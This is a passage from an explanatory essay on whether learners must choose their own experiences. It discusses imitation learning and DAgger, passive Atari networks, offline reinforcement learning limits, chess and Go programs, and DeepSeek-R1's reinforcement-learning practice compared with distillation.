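Lampinen's network chose none of its training data, but this passive training taught it how to find out, by intervening, whether D affected E in a new system. It did have to choose its interventions after training. The answer was not in its training data, and a follow-up experiment showed that observing the new system without intervening was not enough.

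Whether the network counts as a learner that did not choose its experiences depends on when learning ends. Its training was passive and produced a general skill. It then used that skill to discover something new about each system, which is also learning in the everyday sense, even though the network no longer changed. The network therefore did not need to choose its experiences during training. Somebody had to intervene to discover a new causal link, but as in the search for a boundary, it need not have been the learner.

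Developers can therefore make these decisions separately. They can train a model on records of past experiments and use it only to answer questions, without letting it run new experiments. If they want it to discover causes that nobody has established, they can let either the model or people choose the experiments. This choice matters because an intervention changes the system under study. On a real hospital ward, each of the 15 experiments in Chen's test would have changed how patients were treated.

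## Learning from one's own mistakes: systems trained to act

The network in Lampinen's study learned how to do experiments by predicting an expert's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. Engineers record an expert at work and train a system to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. The system needs no reward and does not have to explore. Engineers have used this method for self-driving cars, helicopters and robots.

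A system that acts changes what it sees next. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. It makes a small steering error and drifts towards the kerb. None of the recordings show a car that close to the kerb, so the program is more likely to steer wrongly again, and each error can take it further from anything it has learned to handle.

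### How small errors multiply

Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much damage this can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task has T steps, and an imitator disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations the expert visits. If each step can lose at most one point, the imitator loses at most T²ε more points than the expert over the whole task. This is because the first error can come at any of the T steps, with probability about ε at each, and can spoil up to T steps.

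With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100 points. A learner can lose at most 100 points in 100 steps, so the bound allows for complete failure.

That is the worst case the theorem permits, and actual problems can be less severe. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one simple problem:

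T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + ½.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, this gives about 29 mistakes. A program would average the same number if it had to write the letter A 100 times by copying the last letter it wrote, and 1% of the time it wrote B for A or A for B. After one slip, it would copy the wrong letter until it slipped again. If someone corrected the previous letter every time, as happens in training, it would average only one mistake.

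Interactive correction can make the extra cost grow in proportion to T instead of T². If the imitator's error rate is ε in the situations its own behaviour leads to, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is one point if u is 1 and five points if u is 5. If one error can ruin the rest of the task, as driving off a cliff would, u can be as high as 100 and the bound is no better than before. The comparison also assumes the same error rate in both cases, which slightly favours interaction, because a 1% error rate is usually harder to reach in the imitator's own situations than in the expert's.

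Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce errors in those situations. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the imitator trains on the recording. The imitator then performs the task itself while the expert labels each situation with the action he would have taken. The imitator trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

One test of DAgger used a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. When a simple steering program learned only from a human player's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the program drove one lap per round of training, and after 15 rounds it no longer fell off.

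In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its imitator often got stuck against obstacles, where the expert had never been. Imitators trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but this put those situations into their training data, and they learned to get out.

DAgger trains a learner on data from its own policy, but the learner does not choose which situations would teach it most. The kart program drove badly, and the human player labelled the situations it ended up in.

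### When recordings are enough

For over a decade, the T² bound led many researchers to expect that learning from recordings is inherently worse than learning with interactive correction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap disappears under certain conditions.

The argument is based on whole runs of the task instead of single steps. Until the imitator first departs from the expert, both are in the same situations, so a run is equally likely to contain a departure whether the expert or the imitator is in control. A run without a departure loses no reward, and a run with one loses at most the total reward. The expected loss is therefore at most the total reward multiplied by the probability of a departure.

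Foster and colleagues proved that a standard form of training, which maximises the probability the imitator assigns to the expert's recorded actions, makes departures rarer in proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where R is the maximum total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the imitator can choose among, and n is the number of recorded runs. Suppose there are a million possible policies, δ is 5%, and the task has 100 steps worth a point each. About 14,000 recorded runs would then guarantee an expected loss of no more than one point. A task twice as long would need twice as many runs, whereas the older analysis required four times as many.

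This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. An imitator that errs independently on 1% of steps still has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. Foster and colleagues show that long recordings contain enough information to make that rate much lower, but they do not claim that a 1% rate is harmless.

This result requires the expert to always do the same thing in a given situation. The imitator must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and must use the same parameters at every step, as almost all modern systems do. If the expert's behaviour is partly random, the number of runs may again have to grow with the square of the task's length, but in general interactive correction cannot avoid this either.

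In experiments with a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, the imitators' losses did not grow noticeably with the length of the task. They did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert's policy, which had to become more complex for longer strings.

The kart and Mario imitators probably did not meet the second condition. A simple steering formula is unlikely to match a human player exactly, and the Mario expert could use information about the game's internal state that the imitator never saw. When an imitator cannot reproduce the expert's behavior, its remaining error may still grow with the length of the task.

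Foster and colleagues also constructed a problem in which deliberate exploration helps. One situation reveals which of two possible experts the learner should imitate, but neither expert ever goes there, so recordings of them do not include it. DAgger does not seek it out either. A learner that goes there on purpose can identify the expert very quickly. Foster and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it shows that choosing what to find out can have a benefit beyond learning from one's own mistakes.

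### Two networks and one controller

An imitator copies an expert's actions. In offline reinforcement learning, a system instead uses recorded rewards to work out which actions are best, so it can in principle improve on the behaviour in the record. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of learning with a yoked design modelled on Held and Hein's kitten carousel.

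The experiment used pairs of neural networks trained on 57 Atari games. Each network estimated the total reward that would follow each possible action. When playing, it usually took the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. During training, only one network in each pair, the active one, controlled the game. Its latest million steps of experience were kept in a store, and both networks trained on the same samples from this store in the same order. The two networks had the same structure and learning rule, and differed only in their random starting values. Training lasted 200 million steps, with regular tests in which each network played by itself.

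The passive networks generally did much worse than their active partners, and on many games they learned very little. Across the 57 games, the two networks disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of situations on average. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions the active network usually took, but less so for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and these errors grew during training. Other learning systems and simpler control problems gave similar results.

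Ostrovski and colleagues then made the test easier for the passive network. They trained one network, copied it, and stopped training the original, which kept playing while the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore began with the same policy that produced its data, and played just as well. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest of the four games they tested. When they instead trained the copy on a fixed store of a million earlier steps, its performance declined more slowly, probably because the store contained the behaviour of many earlier versions of the network.

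### Actions nobody tried

Suppose the active network almost always turns left at a certain point in a game. The passive network is trained on what happens after a left turn, but has to estimate the value of turning right from other situations. If its estimate is too high, it will turn right in the test and lose. An active network with the same wrong estimate would turn right during training, lose, and lower the estimate. The game data therefore correct the active network's errors but not necessarily the passive network's. A passive network copied from the active one starts with the same estimates, but further training changes them, and it never acts on the new ones during training.

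Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible contributors to the failure. The first was bootstrapping, in which a network uses its own estimates of later rewards as part of its training target, which can spread an error from one situation to many others. Bootstrapping made the errors larger but was not their main cause. When the researchers gave the passive network the active network's targets, it no longer made larger estimates than the active network, but its play improved only slightly. Copies also collapsed when they trained without bootstrapping, using the rewards that had actually followed each action.

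The data mattered much more. When the active network took more random actions, the passive network came closer to matching it. This could partly have been because random actions made the active network play worse, but they also helped when the active network was frozen and its abilities could not change. In another test, the game sometimes ignored an action and repeated the previous one. This made play less predictable without adding actions the network would not otherwise have tried, and it had no substantial effect on the gap between the two networks.

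Making the store two or four times as large delayed the passive network's failure but did not prevent it. Extra training on the same data made the network play worse, so it was not failing because it had learned too little from that data.

The third contributor to the gap was how neural networks generalise. A network uses the same parameters for many situations, so training it on one action can change its estimates for another. In a simple balancing task, the gap was smaller for wider networks and tended to be larger for deeper ones. On the Atari games, the researchers also let the passive network share layers with the active one, and trained only its remaining layers on passive data. The passive network did better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active one when only its final layer was trained passively.

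Two changes closed most of the performance gap between the passive network and its partner. In the first, the previously passive network also played the game and trained on a mixture of its own experience and its partner's. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data was its own, and vanished at 50%. In the second, the passive network learned, through a form of distillation, to copy its partner's estimates for every action, including those the partner rarely took. This greatly narrowed the gap and closed it in some but not all games.

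The success of distillation is strong evidence that the passive network mainly lacked information about untried actions. Copying estimates gave it information about how good the alternatives were, but no control over the game. Training on its own data helped for the same reason, since playing allowed it to try the actions it had overrated. Neither improvement required the network to look for informative experiences, because both networks explored only by taking random actions.

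Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that learning to act generally requires some interaction. Their experiments support this for a standard algorithm designed to collect its own data. They did not test whether methods designed for fixed data, which discourage a system from taking actions the data barely covers, could prevent the collapse in performance.

### What a fixed record cannot teach

Mathematical results show that better algorithms cannot remove every difficulty. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied problems in which the value of any action is a weighted sum of d known features. In a one-step task, a moderate amount of well-spread data is enough to find the weights. But they constructed H-step tasks that need on the order of (d/2)^H samples, even though the data cover the features as evenly as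 possible. With ten features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion samples. Small errors in the estimates for later steps grow as the learner works backwards to the start.

The difficulty can disappear if the recorded behaviour is close to the behaviour the learner must evaluate, or if the features satisfy stricter conditions. In a game with few enough positions, a passive learner could also work out the best policy from a record of the result of every action in every position.

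Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considered a helper who picks the best possible dataset for a learner, knowing all the problems the learner might face but not which one it will get. The learner then receives the exact reward and consequences of each action in the dataset, as if it had infinite data about them. Some problems still require a dataset that grows exponentially with the number of features, because the vital information is in a tiny region whose location differs from problem to problem, and a fixed dataset has to cover every possible location. The same problems are easy for a learner that can adjust its questions as it goes, because it can use earlier answers to find the right region.

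This supports adaptive choice more strongly than the tandem experiments do, but the learner need not do the choosing. Zanette treats the helper and the learner as a single system, so the helper could ask the questions for a passive learner, as with binary search. The theorem concerns the hardest problems of a certain type, and real tasks may be much easier.

### Large records and labelled chess positions

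Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results from fixed Atari data. They trained a network called DQN on each of 60 games and saved everything it experienced, from its first random moves to its best play. Each record contained about 50 million steps. They then trained new networks on these records without letting them play.

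The best offline method, which averages many value estimates in random combinations, outscored the fully trained DQN on 49 of the 60 games. A passive learner could therefore do better than the learner that had gathered its data, although it had a better algorithm and trained for five times as many updates. An offline learner using the original version of DQN outscored the fully trained DQN on only 17 games. Agarwal and colleagues also had the networks play the games at intervals during training, and reported their best scores. Without such tests, it would be harder to know when to stop training.

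Ostrovski and colleagues think their passive networks did worse mainly because they had far less data to draw on at any one time. The larger records also included mistakes from every stage of DQN's training, so the offline learner could find out what happened after many of the bad actions DQN had already tried.

Chess is an even clearer example of good coverage. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations. It then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead.

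The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish the network's occasional blunders more severely, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. When the network's top moves all appeared to be winning, they let Stockfish choose among them, because the network sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing the game.

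The researchers also held a tournament between programs. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above its opponent should score about 91%.

| Program | Main source of training | Looks ahead during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network alone | games against itself | no | 1992 |
| Passive network | Stockfish's evaluations | no | 2299 |
| Value network of Leela Chess Zero alone | games against itself | no | 2418 |
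| AlphaZero | games against itself | yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | evaluations by an earlier Stockfish | yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | games against itself | yes | 2858 |

The passive network, which never learned from its own games, beat AlphaZero's value network. It was about ten times as large, but a passive network with nine million parameters, a third as many as AlphaZero's, still reached a rating of 2025. The programs differ in several other ways, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of self-play, but they show that a network can play chess very well without choosing any moves during training.

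The chess network had an advantage over the passive Atari networks because Stockfish had evaluated the bad moves as well as the good ones. In a test with smaller networks, one that learned only Stockfish's preferred moves solved 66% of chess puzzles, while one that learned the value of every move solved 83%. Most of this difference probably came from the amount of data, since each position provides one preferred move but about 30 evaluations.

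The passive network remained about 400 points below its teacher, Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger network would close the gap, but they consider a network trained this way unlikely to do much better than the program that labels its data. Someone also had to build Stockfish, which finds good moves by examining many possible continuations, including bad ones. The network did not need to try bad moves in play because Stockfish had already tried them in its calculations.

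### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

When the available teachers are not good enough, a system can still improve by learning from its own play, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in the board game Go. In the first, supervised stage of training, described in *Nature* in 2016, a network studied about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the new network beat the supervised one in more than 80% of games. The complete program, which also looked ahead during play, defeated the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

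AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), started with random play and used no human games. At each move it searched through possible continuations, and its neural network learned to predict both the move that this search favoured and the eventual winner. Improvements in the network made later searches better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

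The two programs also differed in their network design and search, so the match does not show how much self-play contributed. A closer comparison is with a network of the same design trained on human games. This network was the stronger player at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero new data suited to its current level, including the consequences of its own mistakes. DeepMind supplied the rules, the goal and the training procedure, so AlphaGo Zero did not choose its own problems. Go can also be simulated perfectly, which made it practical for the program to lose millions of games. Once a program like this exists, a passive network can learn from its moves and evaluations, as the chess network learned from Stockfish's. The first system to reach a given level may therefore need data from its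 own actions, even if later systems can reach that level without it.

### Combining records with practice

Offline learners still needed good coverage in work from 2025. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) obtains theoretical guarantees for a broad class of these learners by assuming that the data cover all the directions in which the learners' estimates could be wrong. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another chess network that learned from Stockfish (version 17) and plays without looking ahead.

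The case for learning from records is stronger for robots than for game-playing programs, because a robot's mistakes take time and can break things. Simulators help, but they often fail to reproduce how real objects slip, bend or stick. Foster and colleagues noted in 2024 that offline imitation was still a dominant approach in practice, partly because an expert may be unavailable or too expensive to hire to correct the learner as it acts.

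Robots can also benefit from practice after learning from demonstrations. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described a robot-control model called π*0.6, which first learned from recorded data by offline reinforcement learning. Robots then practised particular tasks, and people sometimes took over to correct them. On some of the hardest tasks, the complete method more than doubled how much work the robots finished in a given time and roughly halved their failure rate. Developers of language models similarly follow pretraining with practice on the model's own outputs.

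The human corrections serve much the same purpose as the expert's labels in DAgger, since they show what to do in situations that the robot's own errors have produced. Engineers, rather than the robots, chose which tasks to practise, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The mistakes came from the robots' attempts at these tasks.

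## Language models: learning from other people's choices, then from practice

Developers train language models in the same order that Physical Intelligence trains its robots, first on records and then through practice. The records are a large part of everything people have published. The model chooses none of the text it learns from in pretraining, which makes pretraining the largest test of passive learning so far.

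*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, in detail. The model has 671 billion parameters and learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text from web pages and e-books. It is a base model, meaning it has only been pretrained.

People chose what to investigate, try and write down, and engineers then chose which of the resulting pages to use for pretraining. A repair manual exists because somebody took engines apart, and an online discussion of a software bug records what several programmers tried and which attempt worked. Pretraining can therefore show how much a learner achieves when other people choose its experiences, but not what it would achieve if nobody chose them.

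### What pretraining achieves by itself

DeepSeek tested the base model and two models built on it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to practice on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned from both example answers and practice.

| Test | Pretraining only | Pretraining, then practice | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam in many subjects) | 87.1% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
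| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 64.4% | 68.9% | 84.0% |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 58.6% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest for strong school pupils) | 15.6% | 77.9% | 79.8% |

The base model already had almost all the knowledge that MMLU measures, since all of DeepSeek's later training added less than four percentage points. Its score on the mathematics contest was low, and practice alone increased it fivefold. Practice also made the model worse at following instructions, but later training on example answers corrected this.

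Published text may be a poor guide to solving hard problems because authors tidy it up. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that human solutions often leave out the steps where the writer reflects and checks. A textbook proof rarely includes the approaches that failed, so a model trained on proofs gets few examples of recovering from a mistake, much like the steering program trained only on good laps.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

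DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions. Each training step had four parts:

1. The training program picked 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and the result at the end. It chose its words partly at random, so the 16 answers differed.
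3. A checking program compared each result with the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did answers in the required format.
4. The training program compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question. It then adjusted the model to make the better answers likelier, word by word, and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. For an answer with reward r, it is

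A = (r − average reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the model then learns nothing from the question, even though it most needs to learn from questions it always fails. It also learns nothing from questions it always gets right.

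DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, in which the model wrote more than five million answers. During training, the answers became longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though nobody had demonstrated either behavior to it at this stage.

But it may have picked up these habits in pretraining. DeepSeek found that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, its researchers repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions. Practice can therefore greatly improve a model that has not seen answers from OpenAI's reasoning models.

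Practice does not work on every model. DeepSeek had earlier tried it on two small general-purpose models, which started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on the AIME. Practice seems to work only if passive training has already made the learner fairly capable.

In the terms introduced at the start, R1-Zero learned from own-policy data, but it did not choose the questions or decide what counted as a correct answer. (Some newer systems write their own problems, which the next section covers.)

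### Copying solutions and finding them

Engineers can also improve a base model by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that continues next-word prediction on a smaller set of good answers. If practice is better than copying, this might be because the model learns from its own attempts.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another, the model followed directions through a city. It answered with compass points such as "north" during training, but had to answer with "left" or "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

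With the new card values, the model's success rate rose from 11.5% to 15.0% after reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference was larger in the navigation task, where reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8% and supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%, presumably because the model had learned to give compass directions whatever the instructions were.

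These results favour practice, but only partly because of whose answers the model learned from. The practising model could also revise its answer several times after feedback from the checker. Its improvement on the new card values was about half a point with one round of checking and six points with ten. Practice failed completely when Chu and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, because the base model's responses rambled and the checker could not find an answer to score. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap between practice and fine-tuning by filtering the fine-tuning examples, which would leave the learner passive.

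Models also forget less when they learn by practice than when they copy answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated abilities. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those that had practised kept nearly all their old abilities, while those that had copied answers lost a substantial part of them.

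To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also trained the model to avoid wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers preserved old abilities better than the other two, and training the model to avoid wrong answers made little difference.

This happens because a model's own correct answers are close to what it would have written anyway. Suppose a network has to name any even digit, and half its answers are already even. Keeping those answers in their existing proportions and dropping the rest changes its behaviour by −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a teacher instead insists on "0", which the network answers 5% of the time, the change is −log₂(0.05) = 4.3 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues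 found that a closely related version of this measure predicted forgetting well, regardless of the training method.

They then worked out which labels would require the smallest change for a simple digit task like this one. A network that copied those labels forgot even less than one that practised. Copying the answers of a model that had practised worked as well as practising. A learner's own attempts are therefore a convenient source of suitable examples, but a teacher who knows the learner well enough can also supply them.

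### New abilities or more reliable ones

A base model that scores 15.6% on a contest might solve the same few problems every time, or it might solve most of the contest's problems occasionally. In the second case, practice could raise its score a lot without teaching it to solve anything new.

Researchers separate these possibilities by giving a model many attempts. A score called pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

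1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 tries.

Practice can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. On a test with two problems, for example, the base model might solve one 20% of the time and the other 1%. If the model always solves the first and never solves the second after practice, its pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

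Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which covered mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. Models that had practised did better on the first try, but their base models caught up within tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its practised version. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries fell.

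The base models solved problems by valid reasoning, not just by guessing. The researchers took the 25 hardest problems that each model had solved in a set of school mathematics questions and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the practised model had one for 23 of its 25. The coding results were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

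*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an even clearer case for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Practice corrected its answers to 29 school mathematics problems, all of which the base model could already solve within 64 tries. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

All of this is strong evidence that practice often makes existing abilities more reliable. It does not rule out that practice can do more, because pretraining text already contains a lot of school and contest mathematics.

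In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of the training data. They trained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. Practice on problems of this length did not improve pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, on those problems. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could almost never solve. The largest improvement was 42%.

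The model still needed some relevant pretraining data. When Zhang and colleagues moved the same arithmetic to an unfamiliar setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, practice failed if simple examples from the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but worked if they made up 1%.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that earlier fine-tuning causes the narrowing. They paused the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model at several points and had it practise school mathematics. After only four billion tokens of pretraining, practice raised its pass@1 from about 2% to 18%, although some runs failed. Practice straight after pretraining also raised pass@32, while practice after supervised fine-tuning lowered it. Earlier fine-tuning cannot fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, because their mathematics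 models also went directly from pretraining to practice. Thirty-two tries may also be too few to show whether the base model would eventually have caught up.

Researchers disagree about whether practice can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models that knew two functions, f and g, learned through practice to compute f(g(x)), which their earlier training had left out. Qu's own small models could carry out each part of a task reliably but sometimes failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. Practice began to help once they had seen a modest number of worked combinations. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same for chains of algebra problems. After seeing two-part examples, a model learned through practice to solve chains of three to five parts, but without those examples it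 made no progress. In *OMEGA* (2025), scores on mathematics problems that required a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most cases.

Longer practice can sometimes overcome this. In experiments described in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs for puzzles and for simulations of bouncing balls. They made almost no progress for a long time, then improved abruptly. One model's performance later collapsed when training continued. *RL Grokking Recipe* interprets the sudden improvement as the discovery of new procedures. But the wait would also be long if the models could already produce the right procedure, but only very rarely. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and each training step has 512 attempts, the first success will take about 200 steps on average, and each success makes the next more likely.

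The difference between a new ability and a more reliable one may matter less than it seems. If a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a thousand trillion attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. In principle, the base model could have written the whole proof, but so could a program that types random words, as Yue and his co-authors acknowledge. Practice has reduced the attempts needed to a feasible number, which is what matters if "require" is read as a claim about resources.

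Somebody had to start the model in this example on shorter proofs, because it would have failed every attempt at the long one and learned nothing from them. Cai and colleagues automated this kind of choice. Their program gave a student model 256 tries at each problem to find those just within or just beyond its reach. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the student copied them before practising on a range of problems suited to its level. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher on average than for the base models, while ordinary practice had lowered it by half a point. As in query selection, the choice of problems depended on the student's progress, but the program made that choice for the student.

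### Imitating a model that has practised

The argument's second premise is that the learner itself must choose its experiences. Distillation tests the weaker claim that every learner must at least make its own attempts. If that claim is false, the premise is even harder to defend.

DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 example answers and trained smaller models to copy them, with no practice of their own. One was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. For comparison, DeepSeek gave another Qwen model of the same size more than 10,000 steps of practice on mathematics, coding and science.

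| Test | 32-billion-parameter model that practised | 32-billion-parameter model that imitated R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The imitator did better on all four tests. Even an imitator with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. Yue and his co-authors also found that an imitator with seven billion parameters solved more problems than its base model, however many tries they both had. It had apparently learned solutions that its base model could not easily produce.

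The imitator received answers from a far larger model, while the other student had only its own, weaker attempts. The comparison was therefore not yoked, and it does not show that imitation is better than practice when the data are equally good. It does show that a model can reach a high level of reasoning without making a single attempt during training, provided that another model has made the attempts. Distillation similarly helped the passive networks in the tandem experiments.

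*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) warns that copying finished answers has the usual weakness of behaviour cloning. On-policy distillation is meant to avoid this by correcting the student's own answers, but using those answers may matter less than the theory suggests. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares both kinds of distillation in students with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Using the student's answers sometimes helped on harder tasks, but most of the variation in results came from the size of each training adjustment and the direction in which training measured the difference between student and teacher.

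The teacher need not have learned from practice. Bansal and his co-authors also trained their model to copy about 23 correct solutions to each problem instead of one. It then solved more problems within 8 or 32 tries than the model that had practised, although practice after copying gave the best results on the first try. Developers could obtain such solutions by running a fixed base model hundreds of times on each problem and keeping the answers that pass the check. The trained model would then learn without exploring, using attempts made by a model that does not itself learn.

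Exploration is harder to avoid at the frontier. None of the models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 matched it on the AIME, and *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. If finding a new solution takes millions of attempts, each building on the last, some system has to make them. As with AlphaGo Zero, this seems to fall mainly to the first learner to reach a given level.

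### What developers disclose

Some developers who publish their methods already divide the work this way, as with the largest and smallest *K2-Horizon* models. A model can also benefit from an earlier model's practice through its pretraining data, which for DeepSeek's and Arcee's models included machine-written text. If the models that wrote this text had practised, a later model can benefit from their attempts before making any of its own.

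It is harder to say how much practice has contributed to the strongest models of late 2026. The comparisons that separate practice from imitation mostly involve models with 100 million to 32 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek results are almost two years old. When a company publishes a model's scores without its training method, a high score could come from better pretraining text, imitation of an earlier model, practice, or more computation for each answer, so it is not evidence that the model had to practise to reach that score.

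## Curiosity and self-set problems in people and machines

Language models mostly practise on problems that people or other programs give them. A learner without a teacher has to decide what to spend time on. Curiosity can be treated as a rule for this choice, where the learner scores each thing it could watch or try and picks the one with the highest score.

### Three rules and a screen of random noise

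The simplest rule scores surprise. An event that the learner expected with probability p has a surprise of

−log₂(p) bits.

Heads on a fair coin flip has a surprise of 1 bit, and a one-in-1,000 event has about 10 bits.

A second rule scores expected information gain, which is how much an observation should reduce the learner's uncertainty about how the world works:

(uncertainty now) − (average uncertainty after the observation).

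Binary search follows this rule and gains one bit from each answer.

The third rule scores learning progress, the recent fall in the learner's own errors:

(error rate a while ago) − (error rate now).

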